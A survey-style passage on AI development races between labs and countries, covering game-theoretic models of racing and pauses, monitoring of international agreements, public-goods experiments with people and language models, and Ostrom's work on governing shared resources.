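To see how much of this gap is due to the contest, Gan removes the link between speed and the prize. The risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. But if each lab first has to count all the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private advantage of speed, including its odds of winning, as it would if it counted all of it. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. In a milder scenario, where full speed carries a 25% risk, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap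 if it comes first and 20% if it comes second, for an average of 44%.

The contest's large role in Gan's results comes partly from his choice of inputs. He assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then sets κ to the value that makes this their best choice. Discounting and the shared hazard can't explain such a fast race, so the contest has to account for it. The labs' payoffs also leave out what they earn from customers along the way, which may be why the best common rule stops research almost completely.

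If the contest matters this much, sharing the prize should improve safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms value the donations as highly as their own success, promising half of those profits has the same effect on safety as halving the enmity between the firms. The promise is a conditional commitment that takes effect only if every competitor signs.

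Gan criticizes the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 for dealing only with safety work, which leaves the contest in place. If every lab in the model raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing harder.

### One careful lab, and more labs

One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the labs would achieve if they all cut to 0.06%. A lab that makes a milder cut, to 5%, achieves a similar share (28%) of the reduction that would result if all three labs cut to 5%.

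Gan finds that, for small changes, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times each lab's other stake, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is less. For three labs the threshold is 3, which happens to be the ratio in the scenario.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about leading by example. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of them work, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all the firms may end up better off. In both models one lab can influence the others, but in Gan's the direction of that influence depends on the size of the prize.

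More labs make the race worse in most of these calculations. In Gan's scenario, two labs put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% risk. Three labs put in 50% and face a 75% risk. Four put in 95%, the most the fixed safety share allows, and face an 81% risk. These calculations assume that a fixed total hazard is divided among the labs, so each lab cares less about its own part when there are more of them. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, each lab may slow down once there are more than three, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

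Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting the industry into more firms raises both speed and danger. They hold the industry's total resources fixed and show that more of those resources go into speed as the number of firms grows. Fixed resources are a questionable assumption for AI, where a new lab often brings new investors, so the comparison may understate how much new labs increase speed.

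When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though each expects building artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, as UChicago Harris reports it, is that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning with a model in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision to race, leaving only the fear of coming second.

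The effect of limiting computing power also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but it can make AGI safer when there are few, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. A cap on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few labs.

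### When a careful country makes the world less safe

The common rule in Gan's first model would look like a solution if there were only one country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country whose developers race regardless of what the first country does. The leading country's labs now act as a single actor, so the model examines what happens after a government has solved the collective action problem among them.

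The follower starts six months behind, meaning that it is now where the leader was six months ago. It advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. At first it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress, but this figure follows from the scenario's assumptions and nobody has measured it.

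If the leader stops, the follower copies quickly at first and then slows down as there is less left to copy. With a constant speed of own research *a* and an initial gap G, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/*a*).

In the scenario, the leader has a lead of 12 months, so it can halt for twice as long as one would expect from the six-month difference.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research. This requires putting about 0.86% of its compute into capability research. If it used only the domestic optimum of 0.06%, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. If the leader keeps its ordinary safety effort and must stay ahead, the best constant share is 2.5%. The global risk is then 57%, compared with 6% for the same kind of domestic coordination without a foreign rival.

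Gan then compares several rules for the leader's labs. A *risk ceiling* slows development just enough to keep the monthly hazard below a limit. A *research lag* lets labs use only older models to help with their research. Without the follower, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%. When the follower races, both rules raise the global risk.

| Rule for the leader's labs | Global risk | Part from the leader | Part from the follower | Global risk if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
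|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with freed compute going to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute going to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |

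(Some parts do not add up to the total because of rounding.)

The reason is timing. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only the last three of the 18 months. In an open race, the leader gets through this stretch while the follower is still well behind, so the follower's systems contribute only 13 points of the risk. A risk ceiling does little while the hazard is low, then holds the leader back at the most dangerous levels of capability. The follower keeps advancing, helped by diffusion from the now very capable leader. Both countries then have highly dangerous systems at the same time, and the follower builds up safety knowledge at only half the leader's full-speed rate. The leader's part of the risk falls from 67 to 49 points, but the follower's rises from 13 to 47.

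A research lag has a similar effect because using older models costs the most when the newest ones are improving fastest, near the end.

If the leader instead pauses early, it builds up safety knowledge while its systems are still relatively weak, and the follower catches up only to that low level of capability. When the leader restarts, it pulls ahead again because, at equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed. The follower's part of the risk is then 10 points, slightly less than in the open race. However, the leader has used up its entire lead by the time it restarts, which leaves no margin for error.

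Fixing the split of compute for the whole period spreads out the delay, which also avoids a long stay near the top. With 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, the global risk is about half that of an open race.

Slowing down as early as possible isn't always best. When Gan stretches the full-speed takeoff period to 36 months, the best time for the leader to start a pause is almost 15 months in, and the global risk with that pause is 49%. What labs do during a pause also matters. The two 12-month pauses in the table differ by 42 points, and the worse one stops safety research.

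The weakest assumption behind this result is that the danger from both countries ends once either reaches the end of the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner can then protect the world from the loser's systems. This gives a quick finish by the leader a large safety benefit. Without the assumption, the reversal disappears, as the last column of the table shows. The risk ceiling leaves the risk at 99%, and the research lag lowers it slightly, to 97%. So the model gives a reason to worry about late slowdowns if the first country to finish can neutralise the other's danger. Otherwise, the more serious problem is that most of the leader's rules barely reduce the risk.

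If the danger continues, the follower's safety work matters much more. A 12-month pause by the leader then leaves a 94% risk. This falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 47% if the follower keeps its own slower programme but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Published safety research is therefore a large positive spillover in this case.

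Publishing capability research would slow the race between labs but shorten the time their country has for restraint. In the Gan model of labs, complete and immediate publication slows the labs to the pace of the common rule, because no lab can get ahead and each lab's research adds to a hazard that all of them share. But that model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the publications. In the model with two countries, halving diffusion extends the longest pause the leader can sustain from 12 to 15 months and, if the leader uses the extra time, lowers the global risk from 29% to 18%.

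In the previous section's model of armies, a group that solved its internal problem gained at the other group's expense. In Gan's scenario, a late slowdown is worse for the group as well, because its people also suffer from a catastrophe that starts abroad.

### How long two countries can pause together

An agreement between the countries would stop the follower from racing while the leader pauses. Gan treats leader and follower as generic roles, but the motivating example is an agreement between the United States and China (as in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal). If both countries pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, the global risk is 27%, only slightly lower than the 29% if the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, and the risk falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger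 from both.

Each country still has a reason to cheat on a pause. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly breaks the pause and succeeds, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, but inspectors can change the incentive to cheat. If a country learns in time that the other has broken the pause, it can restart its own programme, and the cheating country then gets only the 1.0 from an open race.

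Cheating stops paying if the chance *q* of timely discovery satisfies

(1 − *q*) × 3.2 + *q* × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which means that *q* must be at least 32%. A surprisingly low chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive, though a country that broke out anyway would succeed about two times in three.

A discovery is "timely" if it comes within the *response window*. For a breakout by the follower, this window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan sets the restart time at zero in the main example. If discoveries come at random at a rate of *m* per month and the window is *w* months long, a 32% chance of a timely discovery requires *m* = 0.383/*w*, so a shorter window needs more intensive monitoring.

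Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. A country will accept a reduction of at most 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from a joint pause and an open race, so *m* can be at most 0.056. Together, the two conditions require a window of at least 6.89 months.

The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, but it shrinks even if everyone complies. Both countries continue to install computing hardware, so a secret programme that starts later has more hardware to use and reaches the frozen leader sooner. The window is 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. It falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which adequate monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries. At month 24, for example, monitoring would cost 1.8 to protect a gain of 1.5. The gap in capability is still the same then as on the first day, so nothing visible has changed.

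Several terms of the agreement move this date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

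Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer, which raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is therefore less tempting, and the countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. The shortest window that can support the pause falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months. An agreement that only required both sides to stop would not provide these benefits.

The follower catches up sooner when the rivals are more alike. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research can catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, no pause is supportable at the original monitoring cost, although one could start if that cost were halved. A follower that depends on copying is easier to make an agreement with, because copying becomes less useful as the follower nears the leader.

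The month 18.9 figure also depends heavily on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence, which imply that governments see less danger than the scenario contains. If the payoffs instead reflect the scenario's risks, a race is so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after several months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the pause is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the milder 25% scenario, the threat is credible from the beginning, but the countries have less to gain from cooperation, and the pause is supportable for almost no time.

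The assumption that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking the frozen leader is even weaker. In Gan's scenario, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader waits for the scheduled end of the pause and still finishes the takeoff period first, at month 39.6. Breaking out therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps militarily. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the game assumes.

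### Hidden progress

Monitoring has a similar role between labs. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to firms that develop a system internally and release it after a fixed lag L. The system starts to affect profits and risk only when it is released, which is also when the rival first sees it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing therefore gains a lead of L(1 − *g*) before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up.

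With their earlier values for profits and safety progress, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, their formulas give pacing a value of 0.40. Secret racing is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once, so the firms can pace. If the rival takes a full unit of time to notice, during which a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability, secret racing is worth 0.41 and pacing fails. The longest lag in noticing that allows pacing is about 0.6. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and works at any lag if it is above the upper cutoff.

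Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with ongoing access to a lab, could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. They add that firms may benefit from committing to give this access.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model more information makes a race more dangerous, but the players in the two models can use information differently. Armstrong's teams have no agreement to protect, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut safety. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make their restraint depend on what they see. Information about a rival's capability is therefore most useful when combined with a commitment to respond, and may do harm without one.

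*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models how states choose between safety and speed when they know more or less about each other's capabilities. Gan describes its central question as how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. *Information Hazards in AI Races* sets out the same trade-off between spending resources on performance, which raises the chance of winning, and on safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. These races involve no agreement, so they are closer to Armstrong's case than to a monitored pause.

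Inspections can also reveal too much. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the transparency it requires can threaten a country's security, and notes that his own model counts only the resources that monitoring uses. This omission could be important for AI, because a rival might learn how a lab built its models from the same training records that prove the lab has stopped. That would speed up diffusion and shorten the response window the inspections are meant to protect.

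## Experiments with people in nested groups

The models so far assume that people respond to payoffs in particular ways. Experimenters can check some of these assumptions by putting people in small groups inside larger ones and paying them according to what everyone chooses. In the usual game, a player can keep her money, give it to her small group or give it to the larger group. *Me versus just us versus us all* (Wit and Kerr, 2002) studied how cooperation depends on whether people see themselves as individuals, members of a subgroup or members of the whole group.

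### Keeping, giving locally or giving to everyone

In *Globalization and human cooperation*, Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues (2009) ran a game of this kind with adults in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. They recruited about 200 people in each country and gave everyone ten tokens, each worth 50 US cents in local purchasing power. The experimenters doubled any tokens given to a local account and shared the result among four people from the same area. They tripled tokens given to a world account and shared the result among twelve people from three countries.

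| Use of a token | Giver gets back | All recipients get in total | Each player's earnings if everyone uses all ten tokens this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Give to the local account | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| Give to the world account | 0.25 | 3 | 30 |

The most generous choice therefore costs the giver the most. People in more globalised countries gave more to the world account relative to the local one, as did people who took more part in international networks.

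*Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) found no sign, in data from the same project, that loyalty to the world comes at the expense of loyalty to neighbours. People who identified more with the world as a whole gave more at the local, national and world levels. Local identity had no significant association with giving at any level, and national identity tended to go with less giving. These are correlations, so people who feel attached to humanity may be more generous for other reasons. They were also more optimistic about what others would give, and at the world level they overestimated it by more than other participants did.

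Whether people favour the small group depends partly on the return from each group's good. In *Only for my own neighborhood?* (Blackwell and McKee, 2003), participants gave more to the larger group when its good had the higher return. But in later experiments in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan (Blackwell and McKee, 2010, *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?*), participants from all three countries gave significantly more to the small group.

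In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025) tested the effect of offering a local option. They put 1,026 people into groups of six, each split into two subgroups of three, for 20 rounds. In each round, players had one coin to keep or invest. If at least four people invested in the large group, all six received 2 coins each. In some groups, players could also invest in their own subgroup, and if at least two did, all three members received 2 coins each.

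Players invested 68.1% of their coins in the large group without the local option and 44.7% with it. The share of rounds in which the large group met its target fell from 71.4% to 43.2%. The share of coins players kept hardly changed (31.9% without the option and 28.4% with it). So the local option mostly drew coins away from the large group and did little to reduce free riding.

Average earnings over the whole game were slightly lower with the local option, at 32.4 coins per person against 34.6 without it, probably because players had trouble agreeing on which target to aim for. The option made higher earnings possible. A group could earn 18 coins a round if four players met the large group's target and the other two met a local one, compared with at most 14 without the local option. When Pilgrim and colleagues raised the large group's reward to 2.5 coins, investment in the large group recovered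 to 60.7%. Again, the increase came mainly from coins that players would otherwise have invested locally, not from coins they would have kept.

If AI researchers behave similarly, a lab's own safety programme could draw effort away from an industry-wide one without anyone becoming more selfish. A larger reward for the shared programme might bring the effort back.

Punishment is another way to strengthen cooperation in the larger group. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, Kitakaji and Inaba (2026) gave 120 Japanese students 40 points a round for 20 rounds. A point given to a subgroup of three returned two thirds of a point to each member, and a point given to the whole group of six returned half a point to each. In one version of the game, players could also spend points to punish each other, and each point spent took three from the target.

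| | Kept | Given to the subgroup | Given to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 52.6% | 26.4% | 21.0% |
| With punishment | 25.2% | 31.0% | 43.8% |

Players punished members of the other subgroup about as much as members of their own, mainly for giving little to the whole group. Net earnings did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the cost of punishment offset much of the benefit of cooperation.

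Kitakaji and Inaba contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Otten and colleagues, in which punishment failed unless players had already played a simpler game. Otten and colleagues attributed the failure to disagreement about what deserved punishment, since a player who gives everything to her subgroup can be seen as loyal to it or as free riding on the wider group. Even among the Japanese students, some groups settled on cooperating locally and others globally.

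The small group can also help to sustain the large one. In an experiment by Hauser et al. (2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game, and after each round everyone played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours. Players used the second game to respond to what their neighbours had contributed to the whole group, which helped to sustain contributions to the public good. This depends on people knowing what their neighbours did for the larger group, which is often hard to find out about a colleague or a rival lab.

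### Helping one's own side at the other's expense

In the games above, giving to a small group takes nothing from outsiders. The psychologist Gary Bornstein studied *team games*, in which contributing helps one's own team and harms a rival team, much like paying the taxes that fund armies in the hierarchical public-goods game. Psychologists call giving that benefits only one's own group *parochial cooperation*, whether or not it hurts outsiders.

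Suppose there are two teams of three, and each player has ten tokens worth 2 each. A player who contributes a token gives up 2. Each member of her team, including her, gains 1, and each member of the other team loses 1. She loses 1 overall and her team as a whole gains 1, but the six players together lose 2. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 20. If everybody contributes all ten tokens, each player gains 30 from her own team's contributions, loses 30 from the other team's and ends up with nothing.

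A player's contribution in such a game doesn't reveal whether she wants to help her teammates or hurt her rivals. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) separated these motives in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* by adding a second pool that helps the contributor's team just as much but doesn't affect the other team. Players who contributed chose this harmless pool almost exclusively. With the numbers above, each player would earn 30 if everyone put all their tokens into it, so cooperation within teams can produce the best outcome for everyone instead of a very bad one.

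Halevy and colleagues also let some teams talk among themselves before playing, which increased contributions to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one. In a game without the harmless pool, any extra cooperation that discussion produced within a team would harm the other team.

Discussion between teams could do the opposite, since all six players gain if they agree to keep their tokens. No selfish individual would break that agreement, because contributing a token costs her 2 and returns only 1. Loyalty to the team could still break it, because if all the members of one team contribute their tokens while the other team keeps its own, each contributor gets 30 instead of 20. The employees who work hardest for their own lab could threaten an agreement between labs in the same way.

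In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues added an option that helps both groups. People showed less parochial cooperation, which benefits only their own group, when it hurt the other group.

These results are encouraging about people's motives, but Halevy's players gave up nothing by sparing their rivals, because both pools helped their own team equally. A lab that publishes safety research instead of training its next model may give up a lot of revenue. People who won't hurt a rival when their own side gains nothing from it might still do so if the gain were large enough.

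### When an outside rule weakens restraint

Higher-level rules often apply to people who already restrain themselves to some extent. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 2000) tested in rural Colombia whether a weak outside rule can undermine this restraint. Villagers played a game in which they decided how much time to spend collecting firewood from a shared forest. Collecting more benefited the individual but damaged everyone's water supply. Without a rule, the villagers collected less than purely selfish players would have.

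The experimenters then imposed a limit on some groups but enforced it only weakly. The villagers began to choose more selfishly and did not end up better off, although standard theory predicted that they would. Economists call this *crowding out*, because an outside incentive displaces a motive that people already had. Groups that could discuss the problem did better than groups under the rule.

Suppose breaking a rule earns someone 1, the fine is 5 and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The expected fine is 0.5, which is too small to deter a selfish person. Someone who had held back for the group's sake may now see the fine as a price worth paying. If inspectors caught half of all offenders, the expected fine would be 2.5. Selfish people would then comply too, so it would matter much less whether the rule had weakened anyone's moral reasons for complying.

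Later experiments in Colombia gave mixed results. Velez, Murphy and Stranlund (2010), in *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources in the Developing World*, studied fishing communities in three regions and found that outside rules and group discussion strengthened each other for some combinations of region and rule, but not in general. Rodriguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas (2008), in *Institutions Influence Preferences*, found that even low fines could stabilise cooperation. They attribute this to the fine preventing a spiral in which people respond to one violation with more of their own. When players rejected a fine in a vote, cooperation rose at first and then eroded.

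Weak regulation may therefore cause crowding out, but it does not do so reliably. For AI, the risk is probably greatest where labs already follow voluntary norms and a new law is too weak to replace them.

### People in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people in a game closer to the models of competing labs. Two participants each played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. The table lists the payoffs for each round, with company A's first.

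| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100, and the two split the prize if they tied. A winner that had chosen Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. The loser faced no such risk.

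The payoffs in a single round form a deadlock, but the prize and the setback can change this. The next table gives the average earnings, calculated from the rules, of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum setback risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | One Unsafe, the other Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 |
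| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, the players prefer an open race. At 60% and 90%, they are in an assurance game. But players can switch during the race, which makes restraint harder to sustain than it appears from the table. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player earns about 99 on average instead of 59.

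Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis covered 338 people recruited online. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The experimenters had predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% version later.

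The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe comes from exploratory analyses, which the experimenters had not planned. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This effect was barely statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and her rival had chosen Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with the participant more likely to choose Unsafe again if she was ahead.

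People's response to their rival looks stronger. If a participant had just chosen Safe, her odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 83% higher when her rival had just chosen Unsafe. But in the planned type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the estimate falls to about 33% and is no longer quite significant (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks throughout.

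The race also leaves out harm to others, the harm that matters most in the models of catastrophe. A setback hurts only the winner who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could also hurt the rival and everyone else. The experiment can therefore test how people compete when their own earnings are at risk, but not whether they would slow down to protect others.

### Language models in the same race

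Researchers sometimes use language models in place of human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play the same two-company game and compared them with the people in the original experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33%. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

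Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues grouped the sequences of moves by similarity and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the people. 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three patterns. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Based on the average earnings above, this is close to the strategy that would earn the most for a player facing a copy of itself. The people were much less consistent, and many took risks even when the maximum was 90%.

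When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to gamble, the Unsafe rate rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, scores on a test of willingness to gamble had almost no relation to later choices. A researcher who used models to simulate company leaders could therefore get nearly any result by changing the description.

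It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail in only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven they compared with people. It correctly answered 97.4% of questions about the rules but only 22.2% of questions about how a move changes the state of the race. Larger models may do much better, but their moves alone don't prove this.

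Two of the language models also played races with more companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five companies, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. So neither became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew, although in most of the formal models more labs make a race worse. This is weak evidence against the formal models, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

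### From players to firms and states

Controlled experiments let Pilgrim and colleagues compare groups that differed only in whether they had a local option, which is almost impossible with real labs. If a model assumes that people ignore their rivals' losses, or that a new local option leaves cooperation in the larger group unchanged, an experiment can show that some people behave otherwise. It can also reveal a mechanism to look for elsewhere, such as disagreement about whom to punish.

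The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. In the AI race experiment, one person decided for a whole company and could earn at most £5 on top of her fixed payment. A real company's decisions come from executives, employees and investors who want different things, and some of them can leave. Kitakaji and Inaba note that their players knew exactly what members of the other subgroup had done, whereas real groups often lack such information. A commentator in Cognition and Culture's *The future of human cooperation* called the six-country study's results "minuscule evidence" on whether globalisation makes people more cooperative, and asked for surveys and ethnographic work as well.

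Each experiment also covers only part of the problem that AI presents, since the nested games leave out the race towards a dangerous technology and the race game has companies without employees. A closer test would put several people in each company, let them vote on Safe or Unsafe or move to the rival company, and make a setback hurt everyone. Experimenters could then see whether an agreement inside one company makes the other more or less careful. Even that design would fit labs better than states, because an experimenter enforces the rules and pays people their earnings, and states have nobody above them to do either.

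## Commons governed at several levels: water, fisheries and climate

Farmers, fishers and water companies have dealt with nested collective action problems for decades or centuries. They share *common-pool resources*, such as pastures, fishing grounds and underground water. Keeping people from using such a resource is hard, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that users could not manage these resources themselves and needed a government or a private owner to do it.

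### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, compared mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, all of which had lasted a long time. Their rules differed so much that no particular rule could explain their survival. She looked for features they had in common and listed eight "design principles":

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
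2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who take more contribute more.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Governments don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
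8. In larger systems, people organise all of this work in several layers, one inside another.

Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary. Several of the principles together support a conditional commitment. A farmer will keep to the rules if she expects most others to do so, and monitoring lets her see whether they do. Monitoring can also take very little effort. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next in line is already waiting when a turn ends, so nobody can easily run over time.

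Ostrom calls the eighth principle *nested enterprises*. One of her examples is a federation of nine irrigation associations in the northern Philippines that share a dam 100 metres long. They build it from bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, and the river destroys it every rainy season, sometimes three or four times. The heads of the associations form a board, which decides when to rebuild and divides the dam into seven sections, one for each work team. Each association recruits and feeds its own workers, fines those who stay away, and manages its own money and canals. The teams work side by side and can see whether the others are keeping up. In 1980, members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid and sometimes dangerous work and missed only about two.

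The board handles only the work no association could do alone, and it depends on the associations for labour. Farmers on a small canal face different problems from associations that share a river. Ostrom argues that rules at one level may not last without rules at the others.

### Groundwater under Los Angeles

In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom recalls that California's water industry shaped her early thinking about polycentric systems. Around 1960 she attended meetings of water users who drew on the basins beneath Los Angeles, where layers of sand and gravel store rainwater. The *safe yield* of a basin is the amount of water that nature replaces in an average year. If users take more, the water level falls and everyone's pumping costs rise. Near the coast, seawater can also enter and eventually ruin the basin.

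California law encouraged groundwater users to take more. Landowners had a right to the water beneath their land, but water companies could claim any surplus. A company that openly took water for five years when there was no surplus could gain a right superior to the landowners'. Nobody knew whether there was a surplus, so lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

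In the small Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 users combined. For some years it refilled the basin with floodwater, which benefited everyone. By the 1930s it was no longer willing to help users who contributed nothing. It tried to negotiate a joint reduction, failed, and sued the others in 1937. The court asked a state agency to study the basin. The agency reported in 1943 that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year when the safe yield was 21,900. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

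Because of the lawsuit, a judge would decide who had to stop pumping if the users failed to agree, whereas before they would have gone on pumping. Nobody could predict his decision. In Ostrom's simplified example, landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet, companies pump 18,000, and the total must fall to 22,000. A judge who favoured the companies would leave the landowners with 4,000, and one who favoured the landowners would leave the companies with 10,000. If they agreed to cut by the same percentage, the landowners would keep 8,800 and the companies 13,200, and both would avoid a long trial. Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to share the cut in this way. The judge made it binding in December 1944, including on the one company that still refused.

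West Basin, on the coast, was a harder case, with about 500 parties. Inland users thought the salt in coastal wells was a local problem until a 1944 study found no natural barrier to the sea anywhere in the basin. The users formed an association to share information, and three of them sued in 1945. By 1952, users were pumping 90,000 acre-feet a year, and the court's expert recommended a limit of 30,000. Even supporters of restraint considered that limit impossible, so a committee of lawyers and engineers negotiated one of about 64,000.

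Their agreement bound nobody until users with at least 80% of the water rights had signed and the court had approved it. By November 1954, users with 82.5% had signed. The city of Hawthorne refused and pumped more, while its neighbours bought expensive imported water. In 1961 the court's final judgment bound Hawthorne too, and the city complied after losing an appeal.

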